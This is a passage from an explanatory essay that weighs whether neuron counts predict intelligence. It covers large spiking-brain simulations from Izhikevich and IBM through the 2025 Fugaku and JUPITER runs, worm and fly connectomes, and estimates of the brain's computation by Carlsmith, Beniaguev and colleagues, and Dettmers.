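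These factors affect how long neurons take to exchange signals. A signal moving at 10 metres per second needs 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain but one millisecond to cross one centimetre. A calculation that depends on many exchanges in sequence will take longer in a brain with long distances and slow fibres. The elephant's cortical grey matter has 3,661 neurons per milligram, compared with 21,450 in the human cortex, so neighbouring neurons are on average about 1.8 times as far apart in the elephant. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, likewise argues that the architecture of neural tissue and the time it takes to process signals limit its capacity.

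It is hard to tell from animals which view is right because the traits often occur together. Crows have many neurons and pack them tightly, while the elephant has few in its cortex and spreads them out. If a whale with 37 billion cortical neurons were less capable than a person, that would count against Herculano-Houzel's view, while the four-factor view could explain it by sparse, slow connections. But a theory with four factors can more easily fit species that are hard to explain than a theory with one, so its better fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

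Both views also require ranking species by intelligence, which some researchers doubt is possible. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* (2009), citing an earlier review by Roth and Dicke, notes that animal intelligence has no universally accepted definition and no standard measure. One proposal defines it as the flexibility to find new solutions to problems, but different tests favour different animals. Captive bottlenose dolphins can learn symbols and handle simple numerical tasks. Paul Manger, who worked on both the elephant and minke whale counts, questions whether this shows unusual intelligence, partly because dolphins don't reach the highest stage in tests of how animals understand objects.

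Measured with the fractionator, a young giraffe and a rhesus macaque each have 1.7 billion cortical neurons. Whether this counts against the theory depends on how intelligent giraffes are, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

### Differences between people

Standard tests make it easier to compare people, but counting neurons requires slicing or dissolving the brain, so researchers measure brain volume in living people with a scanner instead. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* (2019) describes the link between test scores and the volume and thickness of the cortex as one of the most robust findings in brain imaging. A robust link can still be modest. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would show up reliably in large samples but account for only 9 per cent of the variation in scores.

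Volume is also a poor substitute for a neuron count. The cortex is mostly fibres connecting neurons, with only a small part taken up by cell bodies. As a child grows up, the cortex expands and its neurons become less densely packed. Herculano-Houzel adds that a brain structure's mass is strongly related to its number of cells across species, but not between individuals of the same species.

Researchers have found other physical differences that go with higher scores. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* reports shorter paths between regions in the brain's network of connections. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, Goriounova and colleagues (2018) found that people with higher scores had neurons with larger, more complex input fibres and faster electrical pulses. But *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict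 differences in intelligence* (2018), which used brain scans, links higher scores to sparser, less branched fibres. These two results are hard to reconcile. *What single neurons can tell us* (2019) also notes that the properties of individual neurons explain only a minority of the variation in IQ.

Herculano-Houzel herself doesn't expect neuron counts to predict who does better on a test. She distinguishes what a brain is capable of from what its owner has learned to do with it. Two people with the same number of neurons can differ greatly in ability because of practice, opportunity and culture. Two artificial networks with the same number of units can likewise differ greatly in ability because of their training.

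### From animals to machines

Across species, cortical neuron counts appear to explain more of the variation in intelligence than brain weight does, while total neuron counts are a very poor predictor. Nobody can give a meaningful percentage for how much cortical counts explain without a common scale of intelligence and an answer to the whale dispute. Herculano-Houzel's claim is also comparative, so the best available predictor could still leave much of the variation unexplained.

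The surviving version of the premise already concerns architecture as well as neuron numbers. Researchers had to restrict it to neurons in the cortex because of the elephant, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues now point to the cortex's associative regions, which combine information from different sources, as the strongest correlate of intelligence. They also qualify their ranking of the minke whale with "all else being equal in terms of connectivity". The argument for superhuman machines omits both qualifications.

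Animal brains are also less varied than the number of species suggests. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, compared reptiles, birds and mammals and found that the relationship between brain size and neuron number may have undergone as few as four major changes in more than 300 million years. Hundreds of species therefore provide evidence about only a few basic designs, all made of living neurons with a common ancestry.

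Evolution also makes neuron counts informative about intelligence in animals in a way that they aren't in machines. Neurons use a lot of energy, and Ridgway and colleagues argue that a brain shouldn't grow larger unless the extra size brings some advantage. An animal with many cortical neurons therefore probably descends from ancestors that benefited from having them, and it inherits connections and ways of learning that put them to use. An engineer can add a billion artificial neurons to a network without any such history or inheritance. Before training, they would make the machine larger and more expensive to run, but no more intelligent.

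## Computer simulations with billions of neurons

Engineers have built networks with as many model neurons as the human brain has neurons, and one with six times as many. If more neurons meant more intelligence regardless of other factors, those networks should have been at least as intelligent as people. None did anything that anyone would call intelligent. How much this counts against the neuron-count argument depends on what the networks computed and what their builders left out.

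### What a simulation computes

The simplest model of a nerve cell, a point neuron, reduces the cell to a single voltage. The program advances in steps of a millisecond or a tenth of a millisecond, and at each step it does four things for every neuron:

1. It adds up the spikes (electrical pulses) arriving at that moment, each multiplied by the strength of the synapse it comes through. Synapses that inhibit the neuron have negative strengths.
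2. It lets some of the neuron's existing voltage leak away and adds the new input to what remains.
3. If the voltage has reached a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops back to zero.
4. The program schedules that spike to reach other neurons after a delay, which represents the time a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre.

The first two steps amount to

V(t) = a × V(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ sᵢ(t)

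where V is the voltage, a is the fraction that survives the leak, wᵢ is the strength of synapse i, and sᵢ is 1 if a spike arrives through that synapse and 0 if not. Suppose a neuron loses a tenth of its voltage every millisecond, each spike adds half a millivolt, and the threshold is 15 millivolts. Thirty spikes arriving together will make it fire. One spike every millisecond never will, because the voltage levels off at 5 millivolts.

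More detailed models divide each neuron's branching fibres into short compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculate the currents flowing between them.

These rules are easy to program. The hard part is knowing which neurons to connect and how strongly, which nobody knows for mammals. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. For everything else, modellers draw the connections at random, usually following measured averages such as how often one type of cell connects to another. They typically give all synapses of one type the same strength, or strengths drawn from the same distribution. Such averages would be much the same for a cat that knows its way home and a cat that doesn't, because they leave out the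 details that hold what an animal has learned.

### A hundred billion neurons on 27 processors

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating a network the size of a human brain on 27 October 2005. Kulchenko reproduces his account in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. The network had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, and 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to simulate one second of its activity, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. Izhikevich saw alpha and gamma rhythms, regular waves of activity that also occur in real brains, and groups of neurons switching between active and quiet states.

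Even at one byte per synapse, the network would have filled 1,000 terabytes, far more than such a cluster could hold. The program must therefore have generated connections from a rule as it needed them instead of storing each one. The network also had no plasticity, according to Acamedia's *Large brain simulations*. Its synapses didn't change with use, so it had nowhere to store anything it might learn. Izhikevich wrote that he had always been more interested in the smallest and simplest brain that shows intelligence.

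### IBM's "cat-scale" simulation

In November 2009, a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a much faster simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.6 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has by the team's estimate. It used a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, and ran 83 to 1,000 times slower than real time, according to Modha (2009) in *Archives for 2009*. The synapses could change with use, and much of the wiring followed a statistical map of the cat's cortex. When the team stimulated the model, activity spread through it much as it does in recordings from real brains. At other times the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep.

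The demonstration film shows activity spreading across the network in the shape of the IBM logo, but Modha noted that the network was not learning the logo. He also wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", explaining that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a thinking system.

Within days Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, sent IBM's chief technology officer a furious letter and copied it to reporters. In the transcript posted by jbenet (2012), Markram calls the announcement a "mass deception of the public" and says the model is "light years away from a cat brain" and falls short of even an ant's. His main scientific objection was that IBM had used point neurons, which have no branches and no detailed ion channels (the molecular pores that produce a cell's electrical signals). He added that anyone with a big enough computer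 could easily simulate a billion interacting points with existing software.

The charge of deception against Modha is hard to sustain, because he kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). Ben Chandler, a researcher on a competing team in the same US military programme, doubted that other simulators could handle so many processors. The run was an engineering achievement, but Modha and Markram agreed that it had not reproduced a cat's brain.

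Markram's criticism also applied to his own project. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung credited Blue Brain with more realistic neurons, each made up of hundreds of compartments. But Blue Brain also connected them at random, assuming that a synapse forms with some fixed probability wherever two fibres touch. Researchers had already found exceptions to that rule. Seung's larger complaint was that neither project had a clear test of success. He wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

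Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and Modha thought a human-scale simulation at close to real time might be possible in 2019, but neither had been achieved by the end of that year.

### More neurons than a human brain

IBM came closest to a direct test of the neuron-count argument in 2012. In *10¹⁴*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) report a simulation with 530 billion model neurons, about six times the human number, and 137 trillion synapses, close to the estimate for the human neocortex. The simulation's large-scale layout came from a database of connections between regions of the macaque brain. Simulating half a second took about 13 minutes, 1,542 times slower than real time.

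The results show only how run time and message traffic changed as the team added processors. Wong and colleagues state that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. Their model neurons were the basic units of a planned computer chip, simplified to save power and space. The same IBM group did use its simulator to demonstrate networks that classified images, recognised characters and guided robots, but it got those abilities by designing networks for the tasks, not by simulating 530 billion neurons.

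A human brain cut off from its senses wouldn't do anything impressive in half a second either, so the networks' lack of behaviour is weak evidence that they weren't intelligent. A better reason to think so is that nothing in the way people built them could have made them intelligent. The wiring contained no acquired knowledge, and the runs were too short for the networks to learn any. Longer runs were impractical because the simulations were so slow. Even at Modha's fastest figure, giving the cat-scale model one year of experience would have taken the supercomputer 83 years.

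### The largest runs since 2024

Researchers have since increased the detail of simulated neurons more than their number. In November 2025, teams from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a model of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with between nine and ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The model represents each neuron as a tree of compartments, which answers Markram's main objection to IBM. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that each second of activity took 32 seconds to compute. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the activity of a cortex at rest. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, told GEN, a biotechnology news site, that the run was a technical feat but "only the first step".

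Futurism reported that a team had shown that a network could be scaled up on JUPITER, a new German supercomputer, to match the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) conclude more cautiously, in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, that JUPITER could reach that size. Their own largest runs used 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) on Leonardo, an Italian machine, with 225,000 neurons on each, for a total of 230 million neurons, or just over 1 per cent of the number in the human cortex. For larger networks, they had four GPUs build their shares of the network without running it, and estimated the time and memory the whole network would need.

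The network in those runs was random, and any neuron could connect to any other. Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in the macaque cortex, with measured densities of neurons and synapses. It has only 4.1 million neurons because it represents each area by one square millimetre. It ran about 15 times slower than real time and reproduces the resting activity of a lightly anaesthetised monkey.

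| Run | Model neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 4.3 million | Brain-like rhythms |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 83 to 1,000 | Spreading waves, sleep-like rhythms |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | Speed test only |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | 32 | Resting activity |
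| Leonardo random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | – | About 8 spikes per neuron per second |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 | Resting activity under light anaesthesia |

Markus Diesmann, one of the JUPITER researchers, argued in comments reported by Futurism that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". That may well be true of the patterns of activity a network can sustain, but it doesn't follow that a randomly wired network will acquire skills by growing.

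Neuromorphic computers use chips designed to run spiking neurons with little power. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, supports 1.15 billion neurons, according to Asia Business Outlook's *China Unveils Darwin Monkey, World's Largest Brainlike Computer*. In August 2025 Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, supports more than two billion neurons and typically draws about 2,000 watts. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* rates it roughly on par with a macaque. But Darwin Monkey has about 100 billion synapses, or about 50 per neuron, whereas neurons in the human cortex have thousands each.

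The developers also claim that Darwin Monkey combines "advanced thinking abilities" with vision, hearing and language, as insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports. Even if that is true, it would be poor evidence for the neuron-count argument. Two billion neurons is the machine's capacity, like the memory of a laptop, and its abilities depend on the network people load onto it.

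### A worm and a fly

Other researchers have started with far smaller nervous systems whose wiring they can measure. In 1986, biologists published the first connectome, a complete map of the synaptic connections in a nervous system, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They now have about ten for the species. The lack of a working digital worm decades after the first map suggests that wiring is not all that matters.

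Seung explained why nobody had. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the usual rule of summing inputs and comparing them with a threshold doesn't apply. Recording from them to find the right rule is harder than recording from mouse neurons. The original map also didn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit. The worm's 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, and modellers need a different neuron model for each type.

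Zanichelli and colleagues report that models combining the worm's nervous system, body and surroundings now reproduce some basic behaviours. But researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and nobody has a full working emulation.

A fruit fly's brain has well over 100,000 neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as IBM's cat-scale model. In 2009, IEEE Spectrum wrote that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Biologists have since completed the adult fly's connectome, and whole-brain models based on it correctly predict how neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming. A single GPU can run a simulation of that size.

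These models help to show what the large simulations lacked. At least one of the whole-brain fly models uses point neurons, as IBM's simulations did, and with measured wiring it made correct predictions about real flies. This counts against a possible defense of the neuron-count argument, which borrows Markram's objection. On that defense, IBM's neurons were too crude to do the work of biological ones, which line 3 of the argument requires, so the runs never tested whether more neurons make for more intelligence. The Fugaku model has far more detailed neurons than the fly model but largely inferred wiring, and it has so far produced a cortex at rest. The two projects had different aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the wiring was the more serious gap. The worm shows that wiring isn't always enough.

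Even the fly models are far from reproducing a real fly. Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models of several species from 0 to 3 on each of ten features, and no model scored highly on all ten. Most omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and researchers don't yet routinely connect the models to a simulated body.

### Could anyone emulate a human brain?

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

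Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. For a mouse brain with simple neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10^14 operations per second, which one modern GPU can deliver. Memory is a tighter limit, since the model needs one to two terabytes and the largest GPUs hold 288 gigabytes. Data on how brains are wired are much further behind. Mapping the first worm's nervous system cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought that down to about $100. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. In the largest piece of human cortex mapped so far, about a cubic millimetre, researchers have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells.

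A map of the wiring would still not show how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds. Researchers can measure this by recording from living brains, but in mice they have recorded only about a million neurons at once, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent them from recording every neuron. They would have to infer the rest from the brain's structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn how to do this in worms, flies and young zebrafish, whose brain structure and activity can both be measured, and then apply the method to mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

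None of this makes emulation impossible. Scientists can slice and image a preserved brain for as long as they need, and costs have already fallen a lot. A faithful emulation of a person would presumably be as intelligent as that person, because it would copy what the person had learned as well as the number of neurons. Running it faster might give it more than human ability, but adding neurons alone might not.

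The failure of the large simulations does not limit what other kinds of AI can do, since language models write working programs without any connections copied from a brain.

Researchers don't yet know how much a faithful brain emulation would have to include. It might need only neurons and synapses, or also the glial cells that surround neurons, the chemicals that drift between them and the proteins inside them. The answer affects how much computation an emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a single mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second across point neurons and models with five compartments. Blue Brain gave each neuron hundreds of compartments.

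## How much computation a brain does

Brain simulations leave open how much of a neuron's detail matters for thinking. The brain-complexity objection to the neuron-count argument starts from this uncertainty. On this objection, a neuron isn't a simple switch, so anyone who matches artificial units to neurons one for one underestimates the brain by several factors of ten. In its strongest form, it runs:

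1. A biological neuron does much more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold.
2. It takes a whole network of artificial neurons to reproduce what one biological neuron does.
3. A machine with as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons therefore has a thousandth of the brain's computing power, or less.
4. So the hardware forecasts put human-level machines decades too early.

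There is good evidence for lines 1 and 2. Lines 3 and 4 need the further premise that, to think as well as a brain, a machine must reproduce everything a neuron does.

### Computing in the branches

Dendrites are the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes how dendrites also process these signals. Their shape and electrical resistance make signals interact, so the combined effect can differ from the sum. They also contain channels that open at certain voltages and can set off electrical pulses inside the dendrite, separate from the spikes that the whole cell sends out. A point neuron model leaves out these effects and treats dendrites as wires that carry each signal to the cell body, which adds the signals together.

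The NMDA receptor, a molecule that matters a great deal here, lets current into the cell when a signal arrives at its synapse. The amount of current depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses can raise. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so signals that arrive close together in space and time strengthen one another. Suppose one signal raises the voltage at the cell body by one unit, and the neuron fires at four. Two signals on different branches would add up to two units, which isn't enough to make the neuron fire. Two on the same branch, a few milliseconds apart, might produce five and make it fire. A point neuron with the same synapses would respond the same way in both cases.

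Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in which dendrites fired five to ten times as often as cell bodies. These pulses use energy, so they probably do something useful, but it isn't clear how much they contribute to behaviour. Many of the findings about dendrites come from tissue in a dish, and some of the effects appear only with particular patterns of input.

### Training a network to imitate one neuron

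Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They did this in four steps:

1. They took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites and 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment.
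2. They fed random trains of spikes into its synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond.
3. They trained an artificial network to predict the output from the input.
4. They changed the network's size and architecture until it made good predictions for inputs it had not met in training.

As a check, they first imitated a point neuron with 100 synapses, which needed only a network with a single hidden unit (one artificial neuron between input and output). For the pyramidal cell, networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer failed in all the sizes the team tried. A temporal convolutional network, whose units apply the same weights at every moment to a sliding window of recent input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units each. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers.

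The team scored spike predictions by the probability that the network would rate a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without a spike. The seven-layer network scored 0.991, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it equally well. In another test, they kept the receptors but modelled only one branch with nine synapses, and four hidden units were enough. One of the four responded most strongly when signals arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The full cell therefore needed a deep network mainly because its NMDA receptors acted across a large tree of dendrites.

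ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, puts the result at 600 to 900 artificial neurons for each cortical neuron. That greatly understates the computation, because each unit in this network has thousands of inputs. Carlsmith counted the multiplications. The model cell has 1,278 inputs and each unit covers 35 time steps, so every millisecond of output takes

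first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

With one addition for each multiplication, this comes to about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20 million times Moravec's estimate for the whole brain.

### Copying a mechanism and doing its job

Simulating something exactly usually takes more computation than doing its job. A program that simulated the current through every transistor in a pocket calculator would do vastly more arithmetic than the calculator to get the same answers. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does.

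Neurons process information, but it is unclear how much of their complicated behaviour the brain uses. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by trying to teach a real pyramidal neuron something a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith reports that Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. In the team's own model, learning changes only a neuron's synapses, which correspond to the network's inputs, while the deeper layers stay fixed. This implies that a neuron that takes seven layers to imitate can't learn everything a seven-layer network can.

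The study also didn't measure how many living neurons it would take to imitate an artificial unit. An artificial unit multiplies precise numbers and gives the same answer every time. Neurons are noisy, and the estimates Carlsmith collects suggest that a synapse's strength stores between a quarter of a bit and about five bits, compared with 32 bits for a standard floating-point number. Averaging the signals of independent neurons divides the noise by the square root of their number. If one neuron's signal were typically off by 10 per cent, it would take 100 neurons to get within 1 per cent and 10,000 to get within 0.1 per cent. When each system needs many of its own units to imitate one of the other's, those numbers don't show which system is more powerful.

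Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound, since a smaller network might also work, and published their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a smaller one by giving an artificial unit several internal memories that fade at different speeds. Their unit matched the same model cell with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first added up neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed only about 8,000.

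If each of those 8,000 parameters requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a neuron needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons need 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A better imitation of the same cell thus cut the estimate more than a thousandfold. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex, and so leaving out the mostly small neurons of the cerebellum, gives about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

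The neuron was still complex, however. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 memories and strongly nonlinear combinations of inputs for accurate predictions, far more than standard simplified neurons have. Their units also scored over 70 per cent on Pathfinder-X, a test with 16,000-step sequences on which many transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learn nothing. This shows that complexity inside a unit can be useful, at least in an artificial unit that engineers have trained for a task.

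*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) separately varies the complexity and the number of neurons in networks of these units. According to its title, the benefit of wiring that follows the layout of the sensory input depends on how complex the neurons are. If so, the number of simple neurons needed to match a complex one depends partly on how the network is wired.

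All of these figures could also be too low. The networks imitated a computer model that simplifies real neurons, and they did not include learning or the slower chemical signals between cells.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for his report. He wanted to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any task the brain can, given the right software. He compares the question to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder could find a number of bricks that is certainly enough by working out how many would do the work of that steel. The builder still wouldn't know the smallest number needed, or what number was "equivalent" to the old bridge.

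| Method | Starting point | Result in FLOP/s | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 | Plausible, and the evidence he takes most seriously |
| Functional | Programs that do the work of one brain region, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 in the published estimates he lists | Weaker evidence |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the laws of physics | At most about 10^22 | Probably a true ceiling, but not airtight |
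| Communication | Traffic along the brain's connections, compared with traffic in computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Possibly informative, but he had not vetted it |

The mechanistic method resembles Bostrom and Kurzweil's multiplication, with better numbers. Carlsmith takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. One operation per spike is enough if a spike simply adds the strength of its synapse to the neuron's voltage. A hundred allows for finer effects, such as the way the current through a synapse rises and fades.

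Neurons fire far less often than the 100 times per second that Bostrom assumed, mainly because firing takes so much energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Calculating when each neuron fires takes additional computation. The simplest models need 5 to 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about 1,200, or about 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Both totals are within his range, but including dendrites could raise them.

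Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the project, suggested why dendrites might not add much computation. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 operations for the threshold step, or 1,010 in total. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own threshold step, raises the total to 1,120, or 11 per cent more. A dendritic tree can't have more such branches than it has inputs, so the number of operations can rise elevenfold at most.

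This works if the program processes every input at every step, but Carlsmith's estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives about one spike per millisecond, so updating 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond could multiply the computation by 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

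The limit method provides a check on the highest estimates. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second.

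The 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from the seven-layer network would put the brain within a factor of four of this limit. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy. Dividing the limit by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. This check is rough, because a dendrite's shape might combine signals using almost no energy, but it makes 10^21 FLOP/s hard to believe.

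Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave a less than 10 per cent chance that matching it takes more than 10^21. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower numbers.

### Dettmers's estimate

In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Dettmers assumed that the adult brain has about 10 trillion synapses, at least ten times fewer than Carlsmith did, so the number of synapses doesn't explain the gap.

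Part of the gap comes from assumptions about how often neurons fire. Dettmers wrote that most neurons receive inputs and fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, which conflicts with the brain's energy budget. If his total is proportional to that rate, assuming one spike per second instead would lower the total to between 10^18 and 2 × 10^19, and the gap would still be a factor of at least 1,000.

The rest comes mainly from how much computation each estimate assigns to a neuron. Dettmers argued that dendritic spikes make a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network, so he counted a convolution where Carlsmith counted one to 100 operations per spike. He knew of ways to approximate the flow of charge through a dendrite with less computation, but he chose convolution partly because training can adjust its parameters, which would let the model form something like memories. That's a sensible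 reason for designing a network this way, but it makes the estimate depend as much on the method of imitation as on the brain. The later thousandfold reduction in computation for a single model neuron shows how much that choice can matter.

Dettmers considered his estimate a lower bound because it left out learning and most of the chemistry inside the cell. He also estimated that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, though he thought the rest of the brain performs almost all of the important functions. If he was right about both, total computation is a poor guide to intelligence, much as total neuron count is in elephants.

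Dettmers used his estimate to argue that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, even a millionfold error in the estimate shifts the date in a hardware forecast by only 30 years.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.2 × 10^18 by a second method. The range comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, which assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum possible rate. At one spike per second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range.

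*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s for a human brain and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. It notes that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer". It treats the figure as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind. Including processing in dendrites and the slower chemical signals would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude.

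*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, multiplies his figure by 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. It arrives at 10^24 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^16 a second, for the hardest tasks to automate, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction. Since both works build on Carlsmith, their agreement with him isn't independent evidence for his estimate.

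Estimates for a faithful emulation vary far more. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, whose figures range from 10^15 to 10^30 depending on the level of detail.

### Complexity as an obstacle to understanding

Complexity might also delay AI by making the brain too hard to understand. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and argued that it tends to slow progress in understanding the mind, which Kurzweil expected to accelerate.

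Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in the chip, the methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how it processes information. If these methods fail on a chip that people designed, we shouldn't expect them to explain a brain quickly.

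But the complexity brake slows AI only if engineers have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Allen and Greaves acknowledged that programmers might create intelligent software without guidance from neuroscience, but thought that this work was also advancing too slowly. Since then, developers have trained capable systems whose workings they can't explain in detail, even though they can inspect every parameter. The complexity brake has so far predicted progress well in brain emulation but poorly in AI.

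Kurzweil replied to Allen that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because it has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters of four kinds, which makes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, of which about 25 million concerned the brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes, 40 million times as much. Genes therefore can't specify each synapse separately and must instead encode rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly.

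That is a sound argument against the idea that evolution designed every circuit individually. But it applies only to the information a brain starts with, and what an adult knows comes largely from experience. A short description can also be hard to discover or take a lot of computation to run. The rules of Go fit on a page, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games to learn to play well.

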